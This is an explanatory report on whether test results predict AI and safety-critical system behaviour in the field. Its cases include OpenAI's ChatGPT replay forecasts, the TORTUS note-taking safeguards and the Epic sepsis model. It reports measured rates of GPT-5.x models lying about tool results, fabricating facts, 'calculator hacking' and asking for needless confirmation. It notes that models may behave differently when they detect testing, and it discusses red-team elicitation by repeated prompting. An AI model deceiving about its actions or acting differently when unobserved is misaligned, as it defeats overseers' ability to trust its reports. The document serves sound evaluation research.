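American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the same equation to calculate that self-driving cars would have to go 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

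That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate a fatality rate of that size to within 20%, the testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so a road test of a few million miles can be enough to compare those but still too short to settle a claim about deaths.

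The self-driving car company Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. That is nearly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated, but Waymo drove it in cities where it runs a taxi service, so most of the evidence came after it had decided to carry passengers. The record also isn't clean, since Waymo's figures imply about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. This is strong evidence of fewer serious crashes, but it doesn't give a fatality rate because the category combines deaths with serious injuries.

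Waymo's results show a 100% reduction in serious crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta because its cars had none in either city. For the 67.1 million miles driven in Los Angeles, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.045 serious crashes per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. For the 8.6 million miles driven in Atlanta, the limit is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22. Cars that crashed as often as human drivers would have about a 15% chance of having no serious crashes over that distance.

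Some requirements are far stricter than anything asked of cars. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, cite a standard for civil aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. They asked what someone with no prior opinion of a program should conclude after watching it run for $t_0$ hours without failing. Under their model of such ignorance, the chance that it runs for another $t$ hours is

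$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

So after a run without failures, the observer should expect even odds of another run of the same length without failures. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, someone would first need to observe a billion hours without failure, which is more than 100,000 years. If the same reasoning applies to the hospital's summaries, 600 harmless summaries give even odds that the next 600 will also be harmless. The hospital discharges that many patients in about nine days.

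Fixing the faults that testing reveals improves reliability less and less as testing continues. In one military-style command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the estimated time between failures grew 3.6-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. The frequent faults show up early, leaving the rare ones, and a repair can introduce a new fault. A developer's good reputation doesn't make up for these limits. If ten earlier products all met the standard and the observer had no other grounds for an opinion, the chance that the eleventh will meet it is 11 in 12, assuming it resembles the others.

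Littlewood and Strigini concluded that very high reliability can be established only by someone who already had strong grounds to expect it. For example, an observer who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only a thousand, has to more or less believe in those odds before the test begins.

### Adding what engineers knew before the test

Engineers usually know something about a system before a trial, since they may have verified its emergency braking or run simulations. Bayesian statistics can combine such knowledge with test results, but the standard method needs a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify a prior in that much detail, and when a trial produces few or no failures, the invented details can determine the result.

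Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partly specified prior. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) start from a statement such as "we are 90% confident that the car meets its engineering goal". Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses whichever one gives the lowest confidence after the test.

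For a clean record, the worst case is easy to describe. Let $\theta$ be the confidence before the test that the failure rate is at or below the goal $\varepsilon$, and let $p$ be the higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out. The least favourable prior puts all of $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$, so that the good system is only just good enough. It puts the remaining probability just above $p$, where a bad system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After $n$ clean miles, the odds that the rate is no higher than $p$ are then at least

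$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta} \times e^{\,n(p-\varepsilon)}$$

Zhao and colleagues applied this to the human fatality rate, with a goal of one-hundredth that rate. Reaching 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who is 90% confident before the driving starts at 9 to 1, so the odds must rise by a factor of about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who is 10% confident starts at 1 to 9 and needs a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock's 275 million lies between the two.

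The reduction of 200 million miles comes entirely from the 90% prior confidence, so someone has to justify that figure. In a car, it might rest on a fairly simple backup system that can bring the vehicle to a safe stop and that engineers can check by conventional methods. The hospital might install ordinary software that blocks any draft naming a drug that isn't on the patient's chart. An engineer could verify that rule far more thoroughly than the language model, but it wouldn't catch a wrong dose. The method never supports a claim stricter than the engineering goal, however far the cars drive, because the assessor has offered no reason to believe a stricter one.

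All this assumes that the failure rate stays constant. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven safely through a city's winter and now faces its summer. To reuse the winter record, the assessor must also state how confident they are that summer is no more dangerous. In the paper's numerical example this is 90%, on the grounds that difficult situations make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. (The two shares motivate the 90%, but no formula derives it from them.)

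Suppose the car gets through 200 summer situations without failing. We can then be at least 84.4% confident that its summer failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 winter situations without a failure raises that minimum to about 89.9%, as much as about 120 more clean summer situations would. Further winter driving helps less and less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is no worse than winter.

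The hospital could make this kind of argument about a ward with simpler patients, but not about lighter review, because removing a check is unlikely to reduce the number of errors that get through. Changes to the system itself are even harder to address. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave them to future work, and Salako and Muhammad limit their results to periods between significant updates or changes of surroundings.

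### A search is not a sample

None of these calculations can turn red-team results into a failure rate, because red teams choose prompts that are likely to cause failures. If 5 of 200 attempts work, a more skilled team might have made 50 work on the same model, and ordinary users might never encounter any of those failures. The attempts in an adaptive campaign aren't independent either.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI compared the two kinds of evidence in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They looked at types of harmful content whose frequency had changed by at least half from one model to the next. They correctly predicted whether the content would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases when they used replies to a representative sample of real conversations, but in only 7 when they used prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before,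 which is about as good as tossing a coin. The difficult prompts are still useful for showing how a model behaves in situations that a sample of ordinary traffic would almost never contain.

A reproduced failure proves that the failure is possible, however the team found it. When the team finds nothing, the value of the result depends on how likely it was to find a failure that existed. Let $q$ be the probability, before the search, that the system has a certain weakness, and $s$ the probability that this team would find it if it were there. After a search that finds nothing, the probability of the weakness is

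$$\frac{q(1-s)}{q(1-s) + (1-q)}$$

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system has a particular weakness, and a team tests for it and reports finding nothing. If the team would catch the weakness nine times in ten, its report lowers the probability to 9%. The same report lowers it only to 44% if the team would catch the weakness one time in five.

Red-team reports seldom include $s$ or anything like it. It depends on how long the testers worked, what they knew about the subject, and whether they could see inside the model or only send it messages, all of which they can describe. Testers could also estimate $s$ by planting known weaknesses in a copy of the system and counting how many the team finds. That estimate would be too high if the real weaknesses are subtler than the planted ones.

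Repeating a prompt can matter as much as devising a clever one, because language models normally choose their words partly at random. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that many prompts that a model nearly always refuses will occasionally produce the harmful answer. If a prompt works one time in 200, a tester has a 0.5% chance of seeing it work in one try and a 78% chance of seeing it work at least once in 300 tries.

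Jones and colleagues note that a program that optimises prompts to make a model fail can find failures too rare ever to come up in practice. It can also miss common failures if it searches the wrong kind of input or gets stuck before it reaches the most effective prompt.

### Forecasting failures that no test has seen

The rule of three counts each trial as a pass or a fail, so a prompt with a 1% chance of causing harm usually looks the same as one with no chance. Jones and colleagues instead measure each prompt's chance of causing harm, which they call its elicitation probability. They then track how quickly the highest probabilities rise as they test more prompts, and extend that trend to larger numbers of prompts.

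As an invented example, suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. One in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of producing the harmful answer, and the worst of the 1,000 has a 1% chance. These chances are $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-2}$, so going from the worst in 100 to the worst in 1,000 shrinks the exponent by a third. If that continues, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have an exponent of about $-1.33$, or a 4.6% chance, and the worst in 100,000 will have a 13% chance, compared with 1% for the worst prompt tested.

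The actual method converts each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory gives reasons to expect that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls along a straight line. If $Q(n)$ is the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, then

$$\log \frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b$$

The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and read off $Q(n)$ for a much larger $n$.

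To check the forecasts, they had a model write many thousands of requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then measured how likely several Claude models were to give a specific harmful answer. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst case among 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the highest ten. For a release decision, overestimating the risk is usually less dangerous than underestimating it.

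A specific answer is only a proxy for harm, because a model can give the same instructions in many different words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole responses and searched them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether at least one request would succeed more than half the time.

They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across a whole deployment. If request $i$ has elicitation probability $p_i$ and each request gets one reply, that chance is

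$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

The chance that at least one request succeeds can be high even when each request's chance of success, $p_i$, is small. If 10,000 independent requests each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds.

The forecasts assume that test requests come from the same source as later ones and that attackers don't learn from their failures, although real attackers do. Ten scores are a small basis for a trend, and a test may be too small to include the kind of request that matters most. Jones and colleagues also checked forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase in scale. They think the trend could extend to billions of requests, but checking that directly would be too expensive. A factor of ten is also a wide margin, since a forecast of 100 failures could mean 10 or 1,000, which might lead to different decisions about release.

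Measuring small probabilities takes a lot of computing, and several papers from 2026 try to reduce the amount needed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity to create a version that produces harmful answers more often. If the altered version gives a certain answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and splits a rare event into a series of less rare steps. For example, if an event takes six steps, and each has a 1 in 10 chance once the previous one has happened, the event has a 1 in a million chance.

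Reweighting works well only if the altered model stays close enough to the original. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids that requirement by sampling only from the original. The method uses the model's internal signals to identify which unfinished responses seem most likely to end in the rare event, and periodically shifts computation towards them. Estimates that take less computation would let testers examine more prompts, but testers would still have to decide which prompts resemble what people will send.

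### Widening access in stages

With a staged release, a developer doesn't have to predict the whole deployment from one small test. By the rule of three, a clean stage of $n$ sessions gives an upper limit of $3/n$ on the failure rate. If the next stage is $g$ times as large, that limit allows up to $3g$ failures in it, however large the service has become. Going from 3,000 sessions straight to 10 million allows up to 10,000 failures. Going from 3,000 to 30,000 allows up to 30, and so does going from 30,000 to 300,000 if the second stage was also clean.

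Salako and Muhammad describe a similar approach for self-driving cars, called "confidence bootstrapping". The operator enlarges the fleet in controlled steps, so few cars are on the road while the evidence is weakest. Safe driving in each step supports a conservative prediction for a limited period ahead. The calculation works only if the steps are comparable, so an operator who updates the software between steps can't simply add the miles together.

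Language models have a further problem, because developers often give access first to the people they trust most. Tests by staff can reveal failures that occur in almost any use. A stage with invited customers can give a rate for the work those customers do, and reweighting may extend that rate to a different mix of the same work. Neither stage gives a rate for misuse, because the developer chose people who were unlikely to attempt it. If 300,000 sessions include no attempt at misuse, $n$ for misuse is zero and the rule of three gives no limit.

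The developer also cannot reuse the record from vetted users the way the winter driving supported a claim about summer. That argument needs a reason to believe that the new conditions are no worse, and vetting is meant to keep out the people who would make them worse.

The model's response to a given request does carry over. If the configuration stays the same, a prompt that has a 2% chance of producing a harmful answer has that chance whoever sends it. So a developer can learn something about public use before release by giving the new model requests that the public sent to an older one. Williams and colleagues did this with ChatGPT in a study of about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. They kept each conversation up to one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply.

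Williams and colleagues' replays left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and outside software that uses the models. Replaying old conversations also can't show how people will change their requests once they discover what the new model can do. Large samples can also miss rare misbehaviour. Before one release, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic. By the rule of three, ruling out that rate takes about 100,000 clean conversations. A service that gives a billion replies a day could stay below that rate and still produce almost 30,000 bad ones.

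A developer could also choose the first public users at random from everyone who signs up, instead of admitting the next most trusted group. Suppose one public session in 1,000 is an attempt at misuse. A random stage of 30,000 sessions would contain about 30 attempts, and if all of them failed, the 95% upper confidence limit on an attempt's chance of success would be about 10%. This is weak evidence, because a 10% success rate would mean 1,000 successes among the 10,000 attempts expected in 10 million sessions. But it is more than any number of vetted sessions without an attempt could provide. Extending the stage to 300,000 random sessions would lower the limit to 1% if all of the roughly 300 attempts failed, provided that the attackers hadn't learned anything during the stage.

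## How well have test results predicted behaviour in the field?

Developers can directly check how well a test predicted behaviour in the field by measuring the same behaviour before and after release, but few have published such a comparison. The most detailed one comes from OpenAI, whose researchers replayed old ChatGPT conversations to forecast how new models would behave.

### Forecasts that OpenAI could check

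Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. They randomly sample recent conversations and have a model that OpenAI is considering releasing write the next reply in each. An automated audit then searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before. The researchers fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share of replies it flags becomes the forecast. If OpenAI releases the model, they grade real conversations the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

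They tried this on releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using 1.3 million conversations held between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour they tracked, 11 concern harmful content or harm to the user, such as hate speech or reinforcing someone's delusions. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 graded the replies before and after release. Using the same grader keeps the comparison fair, but both figures would omit any deception that GPT-5 can't recognise, and the forecast would still look accurate.

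When the rate of harmful content changed by a large amount, replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7. Much of the difference came from extremist content, which accounted for three of the prompts' six misses. The prompts drew no extremist content from any of the models, so they failed to predict the rise in real use from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, neither method was much better than guessing, with the replays right in 8 of 14 cases and the prompts in 9.

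Predicting a rate is harder than predicting whether it will rise or fall. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 per 100,000, the forecast might be 15 or 6.7. Forecast and actual rates were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but assuming that rates would not change would probably give a high correlation too, because some kinds of misbehaviour are nearly a hundred times as common as others in every release.

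Williams and colleagues therefore compared their GPT-5.4 forecasts with exactly that assumption. The replays came closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours but were no better on average. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
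| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was that this would become less common, but it became more common, and the predicted rate was 21 times too low. Assuming no change would have given a rate about three times too low.

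The average depends on how the researchers scored the forecasts. If graders flag $K$ of $N$ replies and the forecast rate was $p$, the score is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K \ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

and lower is better. The score measures how surprising the actual count would be to someone who believed the forecast. Common behaviours weigh more, so being 2.5 times too low on fabricated facts cost the replays more than being 21 times too low on calculator hacking. The success with lying about tools almost exactly made up for the failure with fabricated facts. A developer who cares most about rare but serious behaviour would want a different score.

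The replays predicted a behaviour's rate better than the no-change assumption in 8 of 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of 9 where it changed less. So the method is good at picking up real changes, but it also predicts changes that don't happen. This is a problem before a release, when nobody knows which behaviours will change. For example, the replays forecast that lying about tools would triple and that calculator hacking would fall to about a sixth of its earlier rate. Only the first forecast was right, and nobody could have known that from the forecasts alone.

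The researchers also didn't make all of these forecasts in advance. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. After the release, they improved the replay software and registered a second set before looking at the results. After looking, they found and corrected two errors in the comparison figures. The first set was more accurate than the difficult prompts on seven of nine kinds of harmful content, but its average advantage could have been chance ($p = 0.13$). The second set's advantage was clearer ($p = 0.006$), but it became borderline after the corrections ($p = 0.047$). None of the three versions was significantly more accurate than assuming no change.

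### An unfaithful replay or different conversations?

A forecast of this kind can fail because the replay doesn't reproduce how the model runs in ChatGPT, or because people have different conversations with the new model. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then had it replay its own users' conversations. With the same model and the same conversations, any remaining difference from the actual rate must come from the replay set-up (or from chance). The rest of the error comes from the change in conversations:

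$$\frac{\text{actual rate}}{\text{forecast}} = \frac{\text{actual rate}}{\text{rate in replay of new conversations}} \times \frac{\text{rate in replay of new conversations}}{\text{forecast}}$$

The set-up caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect set-up, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5, so the set-up must account for an error of at least eightfold in the forecast for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that ran the model differently from ChatGPT's software, a problem they have since fixed. The two factors can push a forecast in opposite directions, so an accurate forecast may contain two errors that cancel.

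Conversations also changed while the model stayed the same. Within one release, a behaviour's rate typically varied more from week to week than it did between one release and the next. OpenAI also adjusted the models' instructions during those weeks, so users may not have caused all of this variation. The actual rates for GPT-5.4 come from a single fortnight that began a week after release, so a forecast that matched them could still be wrong a few months later.

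The audit for new misbehaviour had only one real case to find, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the researchers later ran the audit on a replay simulating that model's release, it detected the behaviour, but a later replay badly misjudged how often GPT-5.4 would do it. Detecting one fairly common behaviour is little evidence that the audit would find others. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

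Replaying is harder when the model acts as an agent that edits files or sends requests over a network. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tried this with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. At first, when a third model had to tell a real session from a simulated one, it mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. After that, the third model did no better than chance.

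A realistic session doesn't necessarily give an accurate forecast. OpenAI reported that when GPT-5.4 replayed sessions it had originally handled, its misbehaviour rates were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. This checks the replay set-up, but not whether staff would give a newer model the same work.

Outsiders can't repeat the main study because OpenAI's conversations are private, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors agreed to share their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT. Forecasts based on 100,000 WildChat conversations were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models behaved better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is surprisingly accurate given that the conversations were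 with much older models, but it is a weak basis for choosing between two products.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that predictions from WildChat had errors about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most closely tied to work with tools, such as lying about tool results, as for the other behaviours. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used have no more than two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Such chats give a model few chances to misreport a long task. Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, but they had no private traffic from three of those companies to check the ranking.

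### A safeguard with nothing to stop

The test in OpenAI's study was meant to resemble ordinary use. Safeguards against misuse have to be tested by attacking them instead, and the results can be hard to apply to users who don't attack them. A clear example comes from the AI Airlock, a British sandbox that the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up to examine how medical device rules work for AI. Its second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and received 51 applications, seven of which became case studies, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026).

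One of the seven was TORTUS, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinician's note. Its maker ran the tests and wrote them up for the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). TORTUS is only supposed to document what happened, so the company counts a note as drifting outside that purpose if it contains something nobody said that could affect a clinical decision. In one case the software wrote that a patient had never been exposed to asbestos at work, which could lead a doctor to rule out a lung disease too soon. The company used GPT-5.2 to decide which unsupported statements were serious enough to count.

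The company tested two safeguards. One, called the Shell, compares each passage of a draft with the transcript and removes or rewrites whatever lacks support. The other, the Context Guardrail, screens the extra text that clinicians can type in, and is meant to catch requests that go beyond note-taking. In virtual tests on 100 simulated consultations, the company added text designed to push the software off course, such as a request for a diagnosis and treatment plan. It then did a shadow run on 580 real consultations, processing each one with every combination of safeguards. The share of notes with drift was:

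| Safeguards switched on | Virtual tests | Shadow run |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The case study shows that the Shell was responsible for the fall from 39% to 20%. The Shell alone brought the figure down to 17%, and adding the Context Guardrail didn't lower it further. The company's statistical analysis, which used the share of drifting passages in each note, found a strong effect for the Shell ($p < 0.001$) and no significant effect for the guardrail ($p = 0.363$). The MHRA programme report attributes the fall to "guardrails", which a reader could easily take to mean the Context Guardrail.

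The 30% in the shadow run, which seems to contradict this, may be a misprint. For a yes-or-no result that occurs in a share $p$ of notes, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, or 0.46 when $p$ is 30%. The MHRA case study lists 0.49, which fits a share of about 40%, while the standard deviations for the other seven figures match this formula. The average share of drifting passages also hardly changed, from 2.9% to 2.8%, when the company switched on the guardrail alone.

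The guardrail was rarely needed in the shadow run, because clinicians had typed in extra text in only 87 of the 580 consultations and were rarely, if ever, trying to manipulate the software. So the result doesn't show that the guardrail would fail against someone who was, and the virtual tests showed that it can stop some attempts. A hospital could reasonably keep it as protection against misuse, but shouldn't expect it to improve everyday notes.

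Even the Shell did less well in real use. It eliminated drift from about three-quarters of the affected notes in the virtual tests but from little more than half in the shadow run. It also removed a smaller share of unsupported passages, cutting them from 2.1% to 0.3% in the virtual tests and from 3.0% to 1.0% in 1,745 real consultations. The quality of real drafts also varied much more from note to note, which the company attributes to differences in sound quality, note templates and what users typed in.

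All these figures describe drafts before a clinician has read them, so they don't show how many unsupported statements reach patients' records. Some of these statements were fairly mild, such as advice to seek help if symptoms got worse, which nobody had given in the consultation. The company doesn't store the consultations, so doctors can't go back and grade the same notes.

### Tests that gave away the answer

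A test can overstate performance because the data contain clues that won't be there in use. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in software that locates people underground. Rock and ore slightly distort the Earth's magnetic field, so a phone's magnetic sensor records a different pattern in each stretch of a mine. The researchers walked through two old German mines with several phones and trained models to recognise each stretch.

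Studies of such systems usually cut their recordings into short windows, train on most of them and test on a random selection of the rest. In this study, a window could contain 700 readings and the next could start one reading later, so the two shared 699 readings. Nearly every test window therefore had a close copy in the training data, and a model could score well by memorising that copy.

Platte and colleagues trained 112 model designs for one of the mines and tested each in three ways. They measured precision, which is how often a model is right when it names a given stretch, averaged over all stretches. Median precision was 0.992 with random windows, 0.797 with a new phone, and 0.532 with a new phone used by a different person. When they compared each design's own scores, the random test overstated precision by a median of 0.14 for a new phone and 0.41 for a new phone and person.

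The random test also didn't help in choosing a design. Among the 96 designs that had learned anything useful, rankings in the random test were unrelated to rankings in either of the other two tests, which largely agreed with each other. For several designs, adding data about the phone's tilt raised the score in the random test but lowered it on new phones. Choosing the design that scored best in the random test could easily have meant including a feature that made performance worse in use.

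The researchers returned to the same mine after 34 months with a newer phone and ran the old models unchanged. They could reach only 42 of the original 95 locations. On those, the best type of model had a median precision of 0.42, down from 0.66 in the earlier test with a new person and phone but far above the 0.024 expected from guessing. About 18% of the time, it placed the user in a part of the mine that nobody had entered. Some of the decline may have come from the test itself, because the original markers had gone and the team had to reconstruct where each location began.

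Only two people made the original recordings in that mine, so the study's figure for a new person rests on one change of person, however many designs the team trained. The team also trained one design 77 times on the same data, and 34 of the resulting models were useless, so a good result for one of them would have been weak evidence that the next would work.

The Epic sepsis model is an older and much larger case. Epic Systems, which makes record-keeping software for hospitals, released it in 2018 to warn staff which patients are likely to develop sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model. Epic had developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

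The usual measure of a sepsis prediction model is the chance that it scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. A coin toss would score 0.5. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 for its model, but University of Michigan researchers found only 0.63 in 2021, according to the University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. They tested the model on records of 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays but still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

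Epic replied that the researchers had set the alert threshold too low for doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would have missed even more cases. The AUC of 0.63 doesn't depend on the threshold.

The better explanation is that the two sides had tested different things. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset by when clinicians intervened. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected an infection, when a warning would be no use to those doctors. The Michigan team accepted Epic's calculation but thought its definition of sepsis wasn't the one that matters to patients. Results also varied between hospitals, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites later figures from 0.47 to 0.83.

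Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, and the four systems got 0.82 to 0.92, so this time the developer's claim largely held. All four had adjusted the model first, so the results don't apply to a hospital that skips that step.

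The alert threshold did not carry over in the same way. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to alert staff at a score of 14 and another at 37. Even then, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. The study also excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because the model can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. The headline figure therefore leaves out these patients, for whom the model was not useful.

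The model was already in use, so its alerts may have prompted some of the antibiotics and blood cultures that the researchers used to identify sepsis. That would make the model look more accurate than it was. Recorded sepsis rates didn't change when the hospitals switched versions, so this effect was probably small.

The second version did better than the first at all four health systems. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still had the first version, four years after the Michigan study.

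### Comparisons held up better than rates

In these cases, findings that one thing was better than another mostly held in the field, but exact figures mostly did not. The Shell reduced unsupported text in both settings, though by different amounts. OpenAI's replays predicted the direction of large changes well, but their size much less reliably. Comparisons hold up better partly because an error that affects both sides equally cancels out. If a replay detects only half of each model's misbehaviour, both measured rates are too low, but their ratio is right.

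The error doesn't cancel when the test favours one of the systems being compared. The random test in the mine couldn't even rank the designs, because it gave higher scores to those that had memorised a particular recording. Similarly, a red team's success rates against two models may not show which is safer in ordinary use if one happens to be weak against that team's favourite attack.

The amount of data mattered less than how closely it resembled real use. Epic's 405,000 encounters didn't make up for its poor definition of sepsis. For the Context Guardrail, 580 real consultations were enough to show that it made little difference to everyday notes. The resemblance doesn't have to be perfect. WildChat's old conversations gave useful forecasts for ordinary chat, but not for behaviour that depended on tools those conversations hardly involved.

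The hospital with the discharge summaries could, at little cost, have the tool draft summaries on the other wards for a few weeks while staff kept writing their own, and a pharmacist could compare a sample. This would show whether the drafts are as good there as on the pilot wards, but not how many mistakes clinicians would miss when skimming, because nobody relies on the drafts in a shadow run.

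These few cases are not a fair sample of AI testing. OpenAI assessed its own forecasts of its own models, and the maker of TORTUS volunteered for a sandbox and tested its own safeguards. To their credit, both published unflattering results, but a developer whose tests had failed badly would have less reason to publish. The typical error of 1.5 is better read as one well-equipped company's result than as what to expect from others. The failure of Epic's first model came to light because hospitals held both its scores and the patients' records, which let researchers check it without the developer's help, but nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for ChatGPT.

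## Does a result hold once the supervision is removed?

The hospital pilot tested the software together with clinicians who checked every draft. If the hospital now tells them to skim the drafts, it will be using a different system from the one tested, even though the software hasn't changed.

Self-driving cars raise the same problem when the safety driver gets out. Language models add a complication, because a model can often detect when it is being tested and may behave differently when it doesn't detect a test.

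### Errors that reviewers absorb

Suppose that 2% of the tool's drafts contain a medication error, which ignores any that the pilot's clinicians missed. If $p$ is the share of faulty drafts and $s$ is the share of those that the reviewer catches, the share of summaries that go out with an error is

$$p\,(1-s)$$

For a hospital with 24,000 discharges a year, this gives:

| Review | Faulty drafts caught | Summaries sent with an error | Per year |
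|---|---|---|---|
| Full check against the record | 90% | 0.2% | 48 |
| Skim | 50% | 1% | 240 |
| None | 0% | 2% | 480 |

The tool performs equally well in all three rows. Someone who audited only the summaries sent under full review would find an error rate of 0.2% and could easily mistake that for the tool's own error rate. Auditing only the drafts would give a rate of 2% but wouldn't show how many errors reach a family doctor. The hospital needs both figures, so someone other than the reviewer has to score the same drafts twice, once as the tool wrote them and once as they were sent.

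The 50% figure for skimming is a guess, because nobody skimmed during the pilot. As with the law firm's memos, omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch. A clinician can notice a missing medicine only by looking at the record, and the hospital proposes to drop that step.

Even the 90% would be hard to establish from the pilot, because 600 drafts contain only about 12 faulty ones. If a pharmacist reviewed the drafts and found that clinicians had caught 11 of the 12, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate would run from about 62% to almost 100%. Across the whole hospital, clinicians could then miss anywhere from almost no faulty summaries a year to about 185.

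Planting errors is quicker. If the hospital slipped 100 known errors into drafts and clinicians caught 90, the interval would narrow to between 82% and 95%. A second person would have to remove the planted errors that clinicians missed before the summaries went out. The result might still overstate how many real errors clinicians catch, because they may be more careful if they know about the exercise, and invented errors may be easier to spot.

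### Scrutiny that declines with trust

Review can weaken unintentionally. In its AI Airlock report, the MHRA warns that people may check a system's output less carefully as they come to trust it. In real use, about 99% of what the note-taking software TORTUS wrote was supported by the consultation, so a clinician might read many notes in a row without finding anything to correct. The workshop participants who raised this risk thought that the rare remaining errors would then be more likely to go unnoticed.

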